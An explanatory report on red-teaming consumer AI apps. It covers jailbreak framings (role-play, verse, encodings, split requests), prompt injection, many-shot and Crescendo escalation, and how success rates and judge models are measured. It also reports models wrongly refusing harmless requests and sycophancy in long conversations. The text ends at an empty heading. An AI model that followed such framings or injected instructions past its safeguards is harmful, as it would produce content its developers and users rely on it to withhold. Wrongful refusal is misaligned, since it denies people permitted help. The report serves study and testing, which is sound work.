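# Red-teaming consumer AI apps: types of adversarial input and how testers set priorities

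## What testers attack, and how they count failures

Red-teaming means probing an AI system for harmful or insecure behaviour by playing the role of an attacker or an at-risk user. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Companies red-team their own products before and after release, and regulators, researchers, journalists and campaign groups do it from outside. In a consumer app, the attacker may be a fraudster or a bored teenager. Testers also play people who mean no harm, such as a child in distress or someone who switches language mid-sentence.

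What testers can attack depends on the product. A companion app is a chatbot that people use, by design or not, as a friend, partner or confidant. Users send it text, and in some apps speech or photographs, possibly every day for months. A music generator produces a song from a description, lyrics or uploaded audio. The worst outputs of the two have little in common. A companion app may answer a suicidal user badly. A music generator may set hateful words to a catchy tune, or reproduce almost note for note a song it has memorised from its training data.

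### How red-teaming differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, usually with automatic scoring, that testers give to every system. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, compares it to an exam. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind most chatbots.) A red-teamer instead reads each answer and adapts the next attempt to it. This finds problems that nobody thought to include in the benchmark, especially ones that take several turns to appear. However, two teams that improvised different attacks can't use their results to rank two products.

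Conventional security testers check whether an outsider can read the database, alter records or take the service offline. IMDA distinguishes this from "content red teaming", which examines what the app produces, and warns that testing prompts alone does not make an app secure. An attacker can usually exploit a flaw in ordinary software every time, but a chatbot's responses are partly random, so it may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth. This accounts for much of the difficulty in counting failures.

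Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online-safety regulator, divides an exercise into four stages:

1. The team plans. It chooses its members, the harm it is looking for and the personas it will play.
2. It writes attacks and runs them, by hand or with another model's help.
3. It scores the outputs.
4. The company acts on the findings, for instance by retraining the model, changing a filter or cancelling the release.

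Ofcom's worked example is a fictional social media service that checks a new chatbot for eating-disorder content. The exercise takes 12 people a combined 143 working days and uses 10,000 prompts, which a language model generates from a handwritten set. Experts told Ofcom that firms struggle with the fourth stage, and that some may skip it in their hurry to launch. One added that a firm is less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to reach, since ordinary users don't behave like that. That reasoning is sensible enough for a search assistant, but users of a companion app may reach 20 exchanges in one evening.

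### The path of a message

Suppose a pupil opens a homework app and asks for help with an essay on rivers. The app's developer rents a language model from a larger company and does not want the app to write whole essays. In a typical product the message then goes through something like this:

1. Account and age settings determine which version of the app the pupil gets, perhaps a stricter one for under-18s.
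2. An input filter, a check separate from the model, blocks or flags messages that look dangerous.
3. The app adds its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The ban on whole essays sits here.
4. The app adds saved memory, meaning notes from earlier conversations, such as the pupil's age or a recent bereavement.
5. The model processes all of this as one long text and generates a reply.
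6. On the way it may use tools, such as a web search or a file reader, whose results join that text.
7. An output filter checks the reply before it reaches the screen.

Researchers often leave most of this out and test the model through its API, the interface that model companies sell to developers. That is cheaper and easier to automate, but the product can behave differently. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and to the matching APIs. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between two successive versions of the model. Giving the APIs publicly circulating system prompts and changing their settings to imitate the websites did not reliably close the gap. These results make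 it hard to assume that jailbreak rates would be the same on both, but they don't show how much the rates would differ, because the benchmarks covered general ability, social bias and sycophancy (siding with the user regardless), and the team switched memory off.

A single layer, such as the system prompt, can greatly change how often an app fails. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbot APIs, with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age and asked for attention to safety and emotional dependence. With the prompt, failures against the clinicians' criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures that encouraged emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. For an app with such a prompt, a test of the bare model would therefore have greatly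 overestimated the emotional dependence failures and been about right on the suicide risk failures, and an outsider could not have known in advance which estimate would be wrong.

Testing on a fresh account can miss risks that depend on a user's history. In real health conversations from four countries, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that whatever made an answer risky, such as an ulcer, recent surgery or suicidal thoughts, was usually already in the user's history. ChatGPT used that history to personalise its advice but did not add warnings. A tester without that history would see a reasonable answer for an average person. To isolate the effect of memory, *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) runs each input with and without it. The paper attributes a failure to memory only if the answer is unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content can be traced to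 something the system retrieved.

IMDA recommends testing the whole app first, as a user would encounter it, and then its parts, either in isolation or by removing one at a time. This order makes sense because an app can fail even when each component passes its own tests, and testers can then use component tests to find the cause.

### Four types of adversarial input

An adversarial input is any text, audio, image or conversation that someone chooses in order to make a system fail. The homework app illustrates four types.

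A jailbreak framing presents a forbidden request, often as fiction or role-play, so that the model no longer refuses it. For example, if the model is not supposed to write essays for pupils, a pupil might ask for a play in which a professor reads a complete essay on rivers aloud.

An edge-case input is an unusual but possible input that the designers did not plan for. The pupil writes half in Welsh and half in English, with erratic spelling, and the app produces the essay because its safeguards don't detect the request. The pupil may not have been trying to bypass them. A change of language alone can make safeguards fail. IMDA describes a test of a manufacturer's internal chatbot in which safeguards that could hold in English failed in Chinese.

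Long-context manipulation exploits the length or accumulated content of a conversation. For example, a pupil might ask for an essay one sentence at a time and have the whole essay after forty messages.

Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a pupil uploads a handout in which a teacher has hidden an instruction for AI tools to mention penguins, and the model then mentions penguins in an answer about rivers. This injection is indirect because the instruction came from a file rather than from the user. IMDA counts jailbreaks as "direct prompt injections", so its injection figures may include attacks that other testers count as jailbreaks.

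The types overlap. A play that the pupil extends over forty messages is both a jailbreak framing and long-context manipulation. So is a technique from Anthropic's research, described by Ofcom, in which one very long message contains an invented dialogue where the assistant keeps agreeing to improper requests. Ofcom also notes that models that withstand single techniques often fail against several at once. Adding up failures by type across studies would count some attacks twice.

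Each type of adversarial input describes a route to failure, while a harm category, such as self-harm or hate speech, describes the result. IMDA makes the same distinction between an attack "technique" and an attack "goal", and testers often write test prompts by combining the two. AIDX, a testing firm, started from 68 questions about culture, race, religion and general safety for a customer-service chatbot, used language models to expand them to 680 prompts, and applied ten attack techniques. The distinction also matters for setting priorities, because severity, or how bad the consequence would be, depends mostly on the harm, while how often the failure happens depends heavily on the route.

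### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the tester was trying to elicit. If 12 of 400 attempts work, the rate is 3%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies count goals instead of attempts, so a forbidden request counts as a success if any one of many attempts at it works.

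Their main example is a study that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older rival against the same model. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. The old one got a single response. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

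which grows quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If a product fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone using a music generator can do roughly the same by pressing "generate again". Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88%. The two studies used different judges and the model is old, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts doesn't depend on either.

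Part of that 83% arose because some of the 160 "forbidden" requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, the researchers found only one request in ten that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if fulfilled. How much a success rate means therefore depends on which requests were tested.

Independence is a strong assumption too. An average of 1% might mean that every request works one time in a hundred, or that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, the rate per request stays at 1% however large k is. Real systems fall somewhere between the two, so the formula gives an upper limit for blind repetition, though a person who learns from each refusal can exceed it.

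For ordinary users, the failure rate per attempt and the amount of traffic are the more useful numbers. At a million messages a day, a 0.01% failure rate means about 100 failures a day, even without an attacker.

A test with no failures also needs careful interpretation. If an app's true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So a tester needs 59 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but even 50 without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%. This is hard to square with its advice to allow zero failures for the most serious content, although IMDA acknowledges that an app that passes may still produce such content in rare cases.

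The starter kit also miscalculates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but the right figure is about 92,000. With 10,000, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once. All of these numbers assume that the trials resemble the use the tester cares about, so the results of 59 polite questions don't show how an app handles role-play.

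### Judge models and their errors

Someone has to decide whether each response counts as a failure, and with thousands of responses testers usually hand the job to a judge model, another AI model with a scoring guide. Judges make two kinds of error: they miss real failures and they flag safe responses. If a is the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, the measured rate will on average be

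s × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each puts their failure rates at 46% and 60%. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses. For the second, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe responses. A league table would put these equally unsafe systems 14 points apart.

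When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. If 1% of responses are failures, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, the measured failure rate is 5.9% and about 85% of the flags are wrong.

Judges can also badly undercount successful attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 responses to jailbreak prompts. The share they labelled as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, one small judge found no compliance, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78% of items, because most of the responses were refusals and both judges labelled those correctly. The scoring guide had a label for evasive answers, such as those that retreat into fiction without harmful detail, and the small judges applied it to harmful answers framed as fiction. In the first set, the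 reference judge found 26 successes among the fictional framings, and two of the small judges missed all of them. As a free check, Bin Safi proposes publishing how often each judge used each label, so that readers can spot a suspicious zero.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on the labeled responses. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, these judges did little better than chance. The selection left out easy refusals, so this result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on everything a chatbot produces, but it does cover the cases on which a reported success rate depends. False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes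 do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of responses has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 attempts. In one of the paper's comparisons, a method that may try up to 10,000 slight variations of a prompt looked like the strongest attack but ranked weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns small general-purpose models sorting all responses, while the other concerns mostly specialised safety judges assessing the doubtful ones. Neither supports a fixed correction that a reader could apply to other people's numbers. Human review of a sample of both flagged and unflagged responses helps, for each product and each type of attack, but human judgments are imperfect too. In Bin Safi's study, two human raters agreed on 85% of items in one set and 79% in the other, and an interviewee told Ofcom that reviewers often reach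 saturation after about 20 hours.

Companion apps and music generators are hard to judge for different reasons. A companion app can fail by leaving something out, which a judge that looks only for harmful text won't notice. Mock and colleagues therefore had their judge rate each conversation against whichever of 22 criteria applied, including whether the chatbot picked up on signs of danger. Their 43.3% is the share of criteria failed, not the share of conversations. With a music generator, a text judge can check the lyrics but not whether the tune belongs to somebody else. Audio also takes longer to review than text, as Ofcom observes, which makes testing more expensive and reviewers more likely to miss something harmful several minutes into a file.

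## Laboratory experiments on jailbreak framings and edge-case inputs

In most experiments on jailbreak framings, researchers give a model a set of forbidden requests plainly, then give it the same requests in a different framing, and compare how often it complies. Without the plain requests as a baseline, a high success rate could simply mean that the model would have answered anyway.

### Why framings work

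Explanations of why jailbreaks work usually start from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous and varied body of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set, so it may understand a request in a form it was never trained to refuse.

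The researchers tried 30 ways of presenting 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models available. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests and Claude with none. To test the first cause, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a show of willingness, and it complied with 22% of the harmful requests. When they told it to begin with a neutral greeting instead, it complied with 6%. The content of the instruction therefore seems to matter, not just the extra text, although the difference is between seven and two successes out of 32 requests.

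The best evidence for the second cause came from requests written in a standard computer encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of these requests, a new weakness created by its greater ability. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, but it was hardly safer, since 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

Training a model to resist one framing did not protect it from others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other method worked.

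Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals, so they could only infer these causes from the models' answers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. Researchers now have some evidence from inside the models, at least for role-play.

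### Role-play and claimed purpose

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four fairly small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 920 harmful requests from two benchmarks. They placed each request in four settings: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical case analysis. Each setting combines an assigned role with a claimed purpose, so the experiment covers both kinds of framing but can't separate their effects.

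The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark. In role-play, averaged over the four settings, they refused between 0% and 10.4%. Part of that drop may be due to a difference in system prompts, because for three of the four models the researchers included a short standard one with the plain requests but not with the role-play versions. A model that doesn't refuse may also give a harmless reply because it misunderstood the request or went off topic.

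A second experiment avoided both problems by keeping the system prompt constant and counting harmful answers separately. The researchers built up each role-play from three parts: a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to the other two raised it by only 12.4 points, though by then it had less room to rise. Testers who vary only the persona may therefore be varying the least important part.

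To see what happens inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Let r be the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests when both are plain, and δ the same difference when both are in role-play. Both are long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers calculated

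⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

which measures how much of the original difference survives. A score near 1 means that role-play leaves it about as strong as before, and a score near 0 means that almost none of it remains. For requests that the models refused plainly but not in role-play, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, and only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the reply begins. When the models still refused in role-play, the second score was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. (These figures are for three of the models, on one of the benchmarks.)

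Under role-play, the models still register the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it has much less influence on how they start to answer, so role-play doesn't seem to work by hiding the harm. This fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalisation, though it doesn't prove that the aim of being helpful prevails. Editing the internal states at the start of the reply could restore refusals, so these states affect the outcome. But the edits were imprecise, and one that counteracted the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in the Llama model and 87.4 points in the Gemma model. It is still unclear whether large commercial models work the same way.

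### Verse, codes and split requests

Other framings change the form of a request instead of inventing a situation around it. The largest recent comparison is by Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They took 1,200 requests in 12 harm categories from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite each one as verse with the same intent. They then sent each version once to each of 25 models from nine providers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for the original requests to 43.1% for the verse.

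| Provider | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Verse made almost no difference to some models, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate fell from 2.3% to 0.6%, so "universal" is too strong a word. The paper's headline figure of 62% comes from a separate set of 20 handwritten poems with no reported prose baseline, so the 43% is the better number to quote. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

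The effect looks like mismatched generalisation, and *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) interprets it that way. But the experiment can't show whether metaphor, rhythm or unusual vocabulary is responsible. Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that smaller models resist verse better, perhaps because they don't understand the request in the poem, but their results are mixed. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model did best, with 1.5% unsafe answers against 6.1% for the largest. Among OpenAI's open models, the smaller did worse, with 23.3% against 8.9% for the larger.

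Several of the harm categories matter for consumer apps, including suicide and self-harm, where unsafe answers rose from 8.3% to 36.8%, and hate, where they rose from 5.4% to 39.7%. Music generators are a difficult case because their users routinely type in verse, so a filter that treated verse as suspicious would block normal use.

An attacker can also split a request into parts. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases in each of their 32 requests, then broke these phrases into fragments within a single message. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the split requests, compared with 3% of the plain ones. Claude v1.3, which had resisted role-play completely, complied with 59%, compared with 0%. Companies have long since replaced both models, so the figures show that splitting can work but not how well it works now. Spreading the parts over many messages is a form of long-context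 manipulation, which needs different experiments.

Combinations of techniques succeeded most often. The strongest single prompt by Wei and colleagues combined several simple techniques and succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On 317 new requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing their attacks, it succeeded 93% and 87% of the time. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes such results to the second cause: a model may resist each technique separately and still fail against a mixture, because the mixture is further from anything in its safety training. If that is right, an app that passes separate tests for role-play and odd formatting may still fail when a prompt combines them.

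### Misspellings, mixed languages and uncertain age

Experiments on spelling have mostly tested it as a way to disguise requests. When Wei and colleagues removed the vowels from their requests, GPT-4 complied with 16% and Claude v1.3 with 6%. When they replaced letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols, GPT-4 complied with 9% and Claude with none. GPT-4's 9% represents three of 32 requests, compared with one when the requests were written plainly, and the difference could easily be chance. They also asked each model to invent its own disguise, which succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-4 and 12% with Claude. One of GPT-4's disguises mixed Spanish with altered spelling.

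These numbers are weak evidence of how an app will respond to a 12-year-old who spells badly, because ordinary mistakes are milder and more varied than a systematic disguise. The danger is often different too. If a child misspells a message about wanting to die, the app may miss it, even though the child has asked for nothing forbidden. A fair test would use mistakes that real users make and compare the app's response to each message with its response to a correctly spelled version. For messages that mix languages, the comparison would be the same message in one language.

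Cases where the app may not have the user's age are harder to test, because the right answer depends on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes stricter limits for users known or predicted to be under 18. OpenAI tested six areas: sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

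However, OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for minors switched on, so they don't measure whether a passing mention of homework or a school bus would lead the system to treat the user as a minor. Recognizing minors could matter a great deal, since Mock and colleagues found far fewer failures when the system prompt gave the teenager's age and asked for extra care. A tester could run each conversation with no hint of age, with an ambiguous hint and with a stated age. If the app responds the same way to the ambiguous hint as to no hint, its protections for minors depend on users stating their age.

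### Wrongful refusals

A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Refusing harmless requests that look harmful is also a failure, such as when a companion app won't talk about a grandmother's death or a music generator rejects a murder ballad.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless requests. Many of these requests concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive subjects. Llama 3 8B, for instance, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". The correlation between wrongful refusals and harmful compliance was practically zero (−0.032), so a model's refusal rate on harmless requests did not predict how well it resisted harmful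 ones.

These results don't rule out a trade-off for developers. With only 21 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. More importantly, a comparison between models doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. Within a single model, the trade-off can be steep. The edits by Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals of harmful requests but also caused many refusals of harmless ones.

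*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, makes the related argument that ranking models by refusal rate alone is misleading. A high rate might mean that a model is careful or that it refuses legitimate research requests. As a reference point, the benchmark adds 15 prompts with no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose, which a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of the time. The same approach would suit a consumer app. For each harmful request, testers can write a closely matched harmless one and report both failure rates together.

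*RefusalBench* counts empty replies and replies blocked by a filter as refusals, which makes sense because the user gets no answer either way. But a developer who wants to fix a wrongful refusal needs to know whether the model or the filter caused it.

### What counts as a success

Many of these experiments score an answer only as a success or a failure. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer to a harmful request as a successful jailbreak and did not score its quality or accuracy. Bisconti and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if it met any of several conditions, ranging from giving step-by-step instructions to merely going along with the request. An enthusiastic reply with no useful content could therefore count the same as working instructions. The 43% figure from Bisconti and colleagues measures how often models failed to refuse, not how much harm would follow, so a company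 can't use it alone to rank a verse attack against a rarer one that produces worse answers.

Companies and their attackers disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. For some of its tests, OpenAI now scores answers by whether they could meaningfully help someone do harm. Both approaches improve on a yes-or-no label but depend more on the scorer's judgment.

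Judge models also make errors, some of which depend on the form of the answer. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested safety classifiers, which researchers often use as judges, by adding a refusal sentence before harmful answers. This changed some verdicts from harmful to harmless in all seven classifiers, perhaps because training data contain few harmful responses that include a refusal. One widely used dataset had none among its responses to harmful prompts, and another had 114, or 0.58% of all its refusals. *RefusalBench* uses a simpler method with the same weakness. For its 15 reference prompts, it searches the first 600 characters of a reply for refusal phrases, so it could record a refusal when a model apologises and then helps.

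The verse experiment used three judge models and took the majority verdict. All three were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them had written the verse. People checked 600 of about 60,000 answers. Bisconti and colleagues believe their rates are probably too low because they used conservative criteria, but they also note that judge models tend to flag too many answers, which would make the rates too high.

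Errors like these are unlikely to explain the whole difference between prose and verse. Suppose the judges' catch rate s and false-alarm rate f are the same for prose and verse. If the true failure rates are a₁ for prose and a₂ for verse, the measured difference is

(s − f) × (a₂ − a₁)

Since s − f can't exceed 1, such errors can only shrink the difference. The judges could exaggerate it only if they made different errors on the answers to verse. This is possible, since Bin Safi's small judges had particular trouble with fiction, but those judges missed harmful answers, which would make verse look safer than it is. The direction of the result therefore seems reliable even if the 35-point gap isn't exact.

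A low score on one single-turn attempt doesn't show that a user who retries, or who builds up to the request over many messages, would fail.

### Current models and their filters

Newer models resist known jailbreaks much better than older ones, at least in their developers' tests. In a post about the development of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

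Some of that improvement may come from the way OpenAI chooses its prompts. The fixed jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, and consist of attacks that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to do badly on them. If the cybersecurity figures come from prompts of this kind, they overstate how much safer the new model would be against new attacks. OpenAI took the useful precaution of drawing half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data, so Astra couldn't score well on those prompts just by having learned that attacker's patterns.

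The models that most ChatGPT users get also improved. Bao Yilong (2026), of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that GPT-6 Sol, the model for paying users, scored 0.980 on severe biological and chemical threats in OpenAI's October tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.954, so failures fell from 4.6% to 2.0%.

Progress isn't uniform, however. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave bad answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat app, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that uses the model in its own app with a different system prompt can't count on the same improvement.

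Testers also need to check which layer of the product a published jailbreak figure measures. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without its production filters, which it says make harmful help much harder to obtain. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much results can differ with and without such filters. SecureBio, an outside testing group, asked several versions of the model for help with evading biological screening. An early version with the filters switched off rarely refused, while every version with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Someone who tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score and missed that, for these requests, the refusals had depended almost entirely on the filters.

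## Experiments on long conversations and saved memory

Single-turn tests miss problems that build up before the latest message. An attacker can fill the context (all the text a model reads before replying) with examples of bad behaviour, or escalate a request in small steps. A long conversation can also drift without an attacker, and saved memories can carry an earlier influence into a new chat. These four mechanisms need different tests and fixes.

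### A context full of bad examples

Language models pick up patterns from the text they are given. A model that reads twenty English sentences, each followed by its French translation, will translate the twenty-first without being asked. In 2024, Anil and colleagues showed that attackers could use this ability to defeat safety training. Their attack, many-shot jailbreaking, uses the long invented dialogue that Ofcom describes. The attacker writes a series of forbidden questions, each followed by an answer that complies, then adds the question they want answered. The model continues the pattern and answers it.

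Anil and colleagues found that the effect grows with the number of examples according to a power law, which *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated on Llama 3.1 8B. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the harmful answer and n is the number of examples, then roughly

−log p = C × n^(−α)

where C and α depend on the model and the type of request. Suppose α were 0.5. Four times as many examples would halve −log p, which would raise a probability of 1% to 10%, and another fourfold increase would raise it to 32%. The formula has no threshold at which the attack starts to work, so testers should try several lengths, up to the longest message the app accepts.

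A limit on message length blocks the crude version of this attack, but a companion app's own bad answers can serve as the examples, because they stay in the conversation and the model reads them as its own. Anthropic tested something similar on its late-2025 Claude 4.5 models. It took real conversations about mental health, suicide and self-harm, some of which older Claude models had handled badly, and had newer models continue them from the middle. The older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.5 in 91%.

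A similar test for sycophancy went much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad answers, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic also thinks the scores reflect a trade-off between warmth and pushback. That is a bad sign for companion apps, since warmth is much of their appeal.

### Escalation in small steps

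Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with an innocuous topic. Each later message refers back to the model's previous answer and asks for slightly more. By the time the request is plainly harmful, the model has already accepted most of the framing, and a filter that checks one message at a time has had little to block. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives Crescendo's success rate as over 70%. *AMT-X* (2026) cites another early result, in which human testers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. However, those attacks differed both in the number of turns and in whether people or machines carried them out.

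More turns also give an attacker more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success within five turns, compared with 35% for a single turn. But if each of five independent attempts had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.65^5 = 88% of the time, so the improvement could come from retrying alone.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, separated the two explanations. They made each harmful request directly, then repeated it with minor rewording over a conversation, and then built up to it from safe topics over a conversation of similar length.

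| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added at most 6 percentage points to the direct rate, while escalation added at least 39. The models are old, but the comparison is much cleaner than most.

Their second experiment, on seven mostly small models, gave less clear-cut results. They varied the questions that came before the harmful request. Questions that grew steadily more harmful worked best or tied for best on every model, but questions that stayed mildly harmful came within 10 points on five of them. Escalation had a large advantage only on Llama 3 (82% against 46%) and Gemma 2 9B (72% against 48%). For some models, then, a series of mildly harmful questions seems to be enough.

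Other studies find that most successes come at the start. In *PsychJail* (2026), which used 543 prompts on each of four models, successful attacks took 1.20 to 1.37 turns on average. The attacking model was rewarded more for succeeding early, so it had learned to put its best attempt first. *ADVERSA* (2026) held five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its two successes against Claude and one against Gemini all came in the first round. The attacker succeeded by changing its approach after a refusal in only one conversation. Five conversations per model are too few to estimate a reliable success rate for either Claude or Gemini. *M2S* (2025) condensed successful multi-turn attacks into single prompts, which often worked as well as the original conversations or better.

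Testers can save money by trying the condensed version of an attack first and using long conversations only for requests that the app still refuses.

Published success rates for multi-turn attacks are hard to compare. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five attack methods on 159 harmful requests with equal limits on turns and retries. The limits and the choice of judge substantially changed the methods' ranking. Combining the best parts of two methods produced one that beat both on 19 of 21 models, so resisting published attacks doesn't show that a model would resist new ones. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 attack conversations of two to six turns. These succeed more often than those in older collections, partly because the researchers kept conversations that had already worked on test models. *MultiBreak* also found that in some harm categories,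 models that look safe in single-turn tests fail much more often in conversation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that every multi-turn test report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation restarts between trials, and whether one harmful reply is enough to count as a success.

The newest models don't show a steady improvement. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, and that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5.

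### Drift without an attacker

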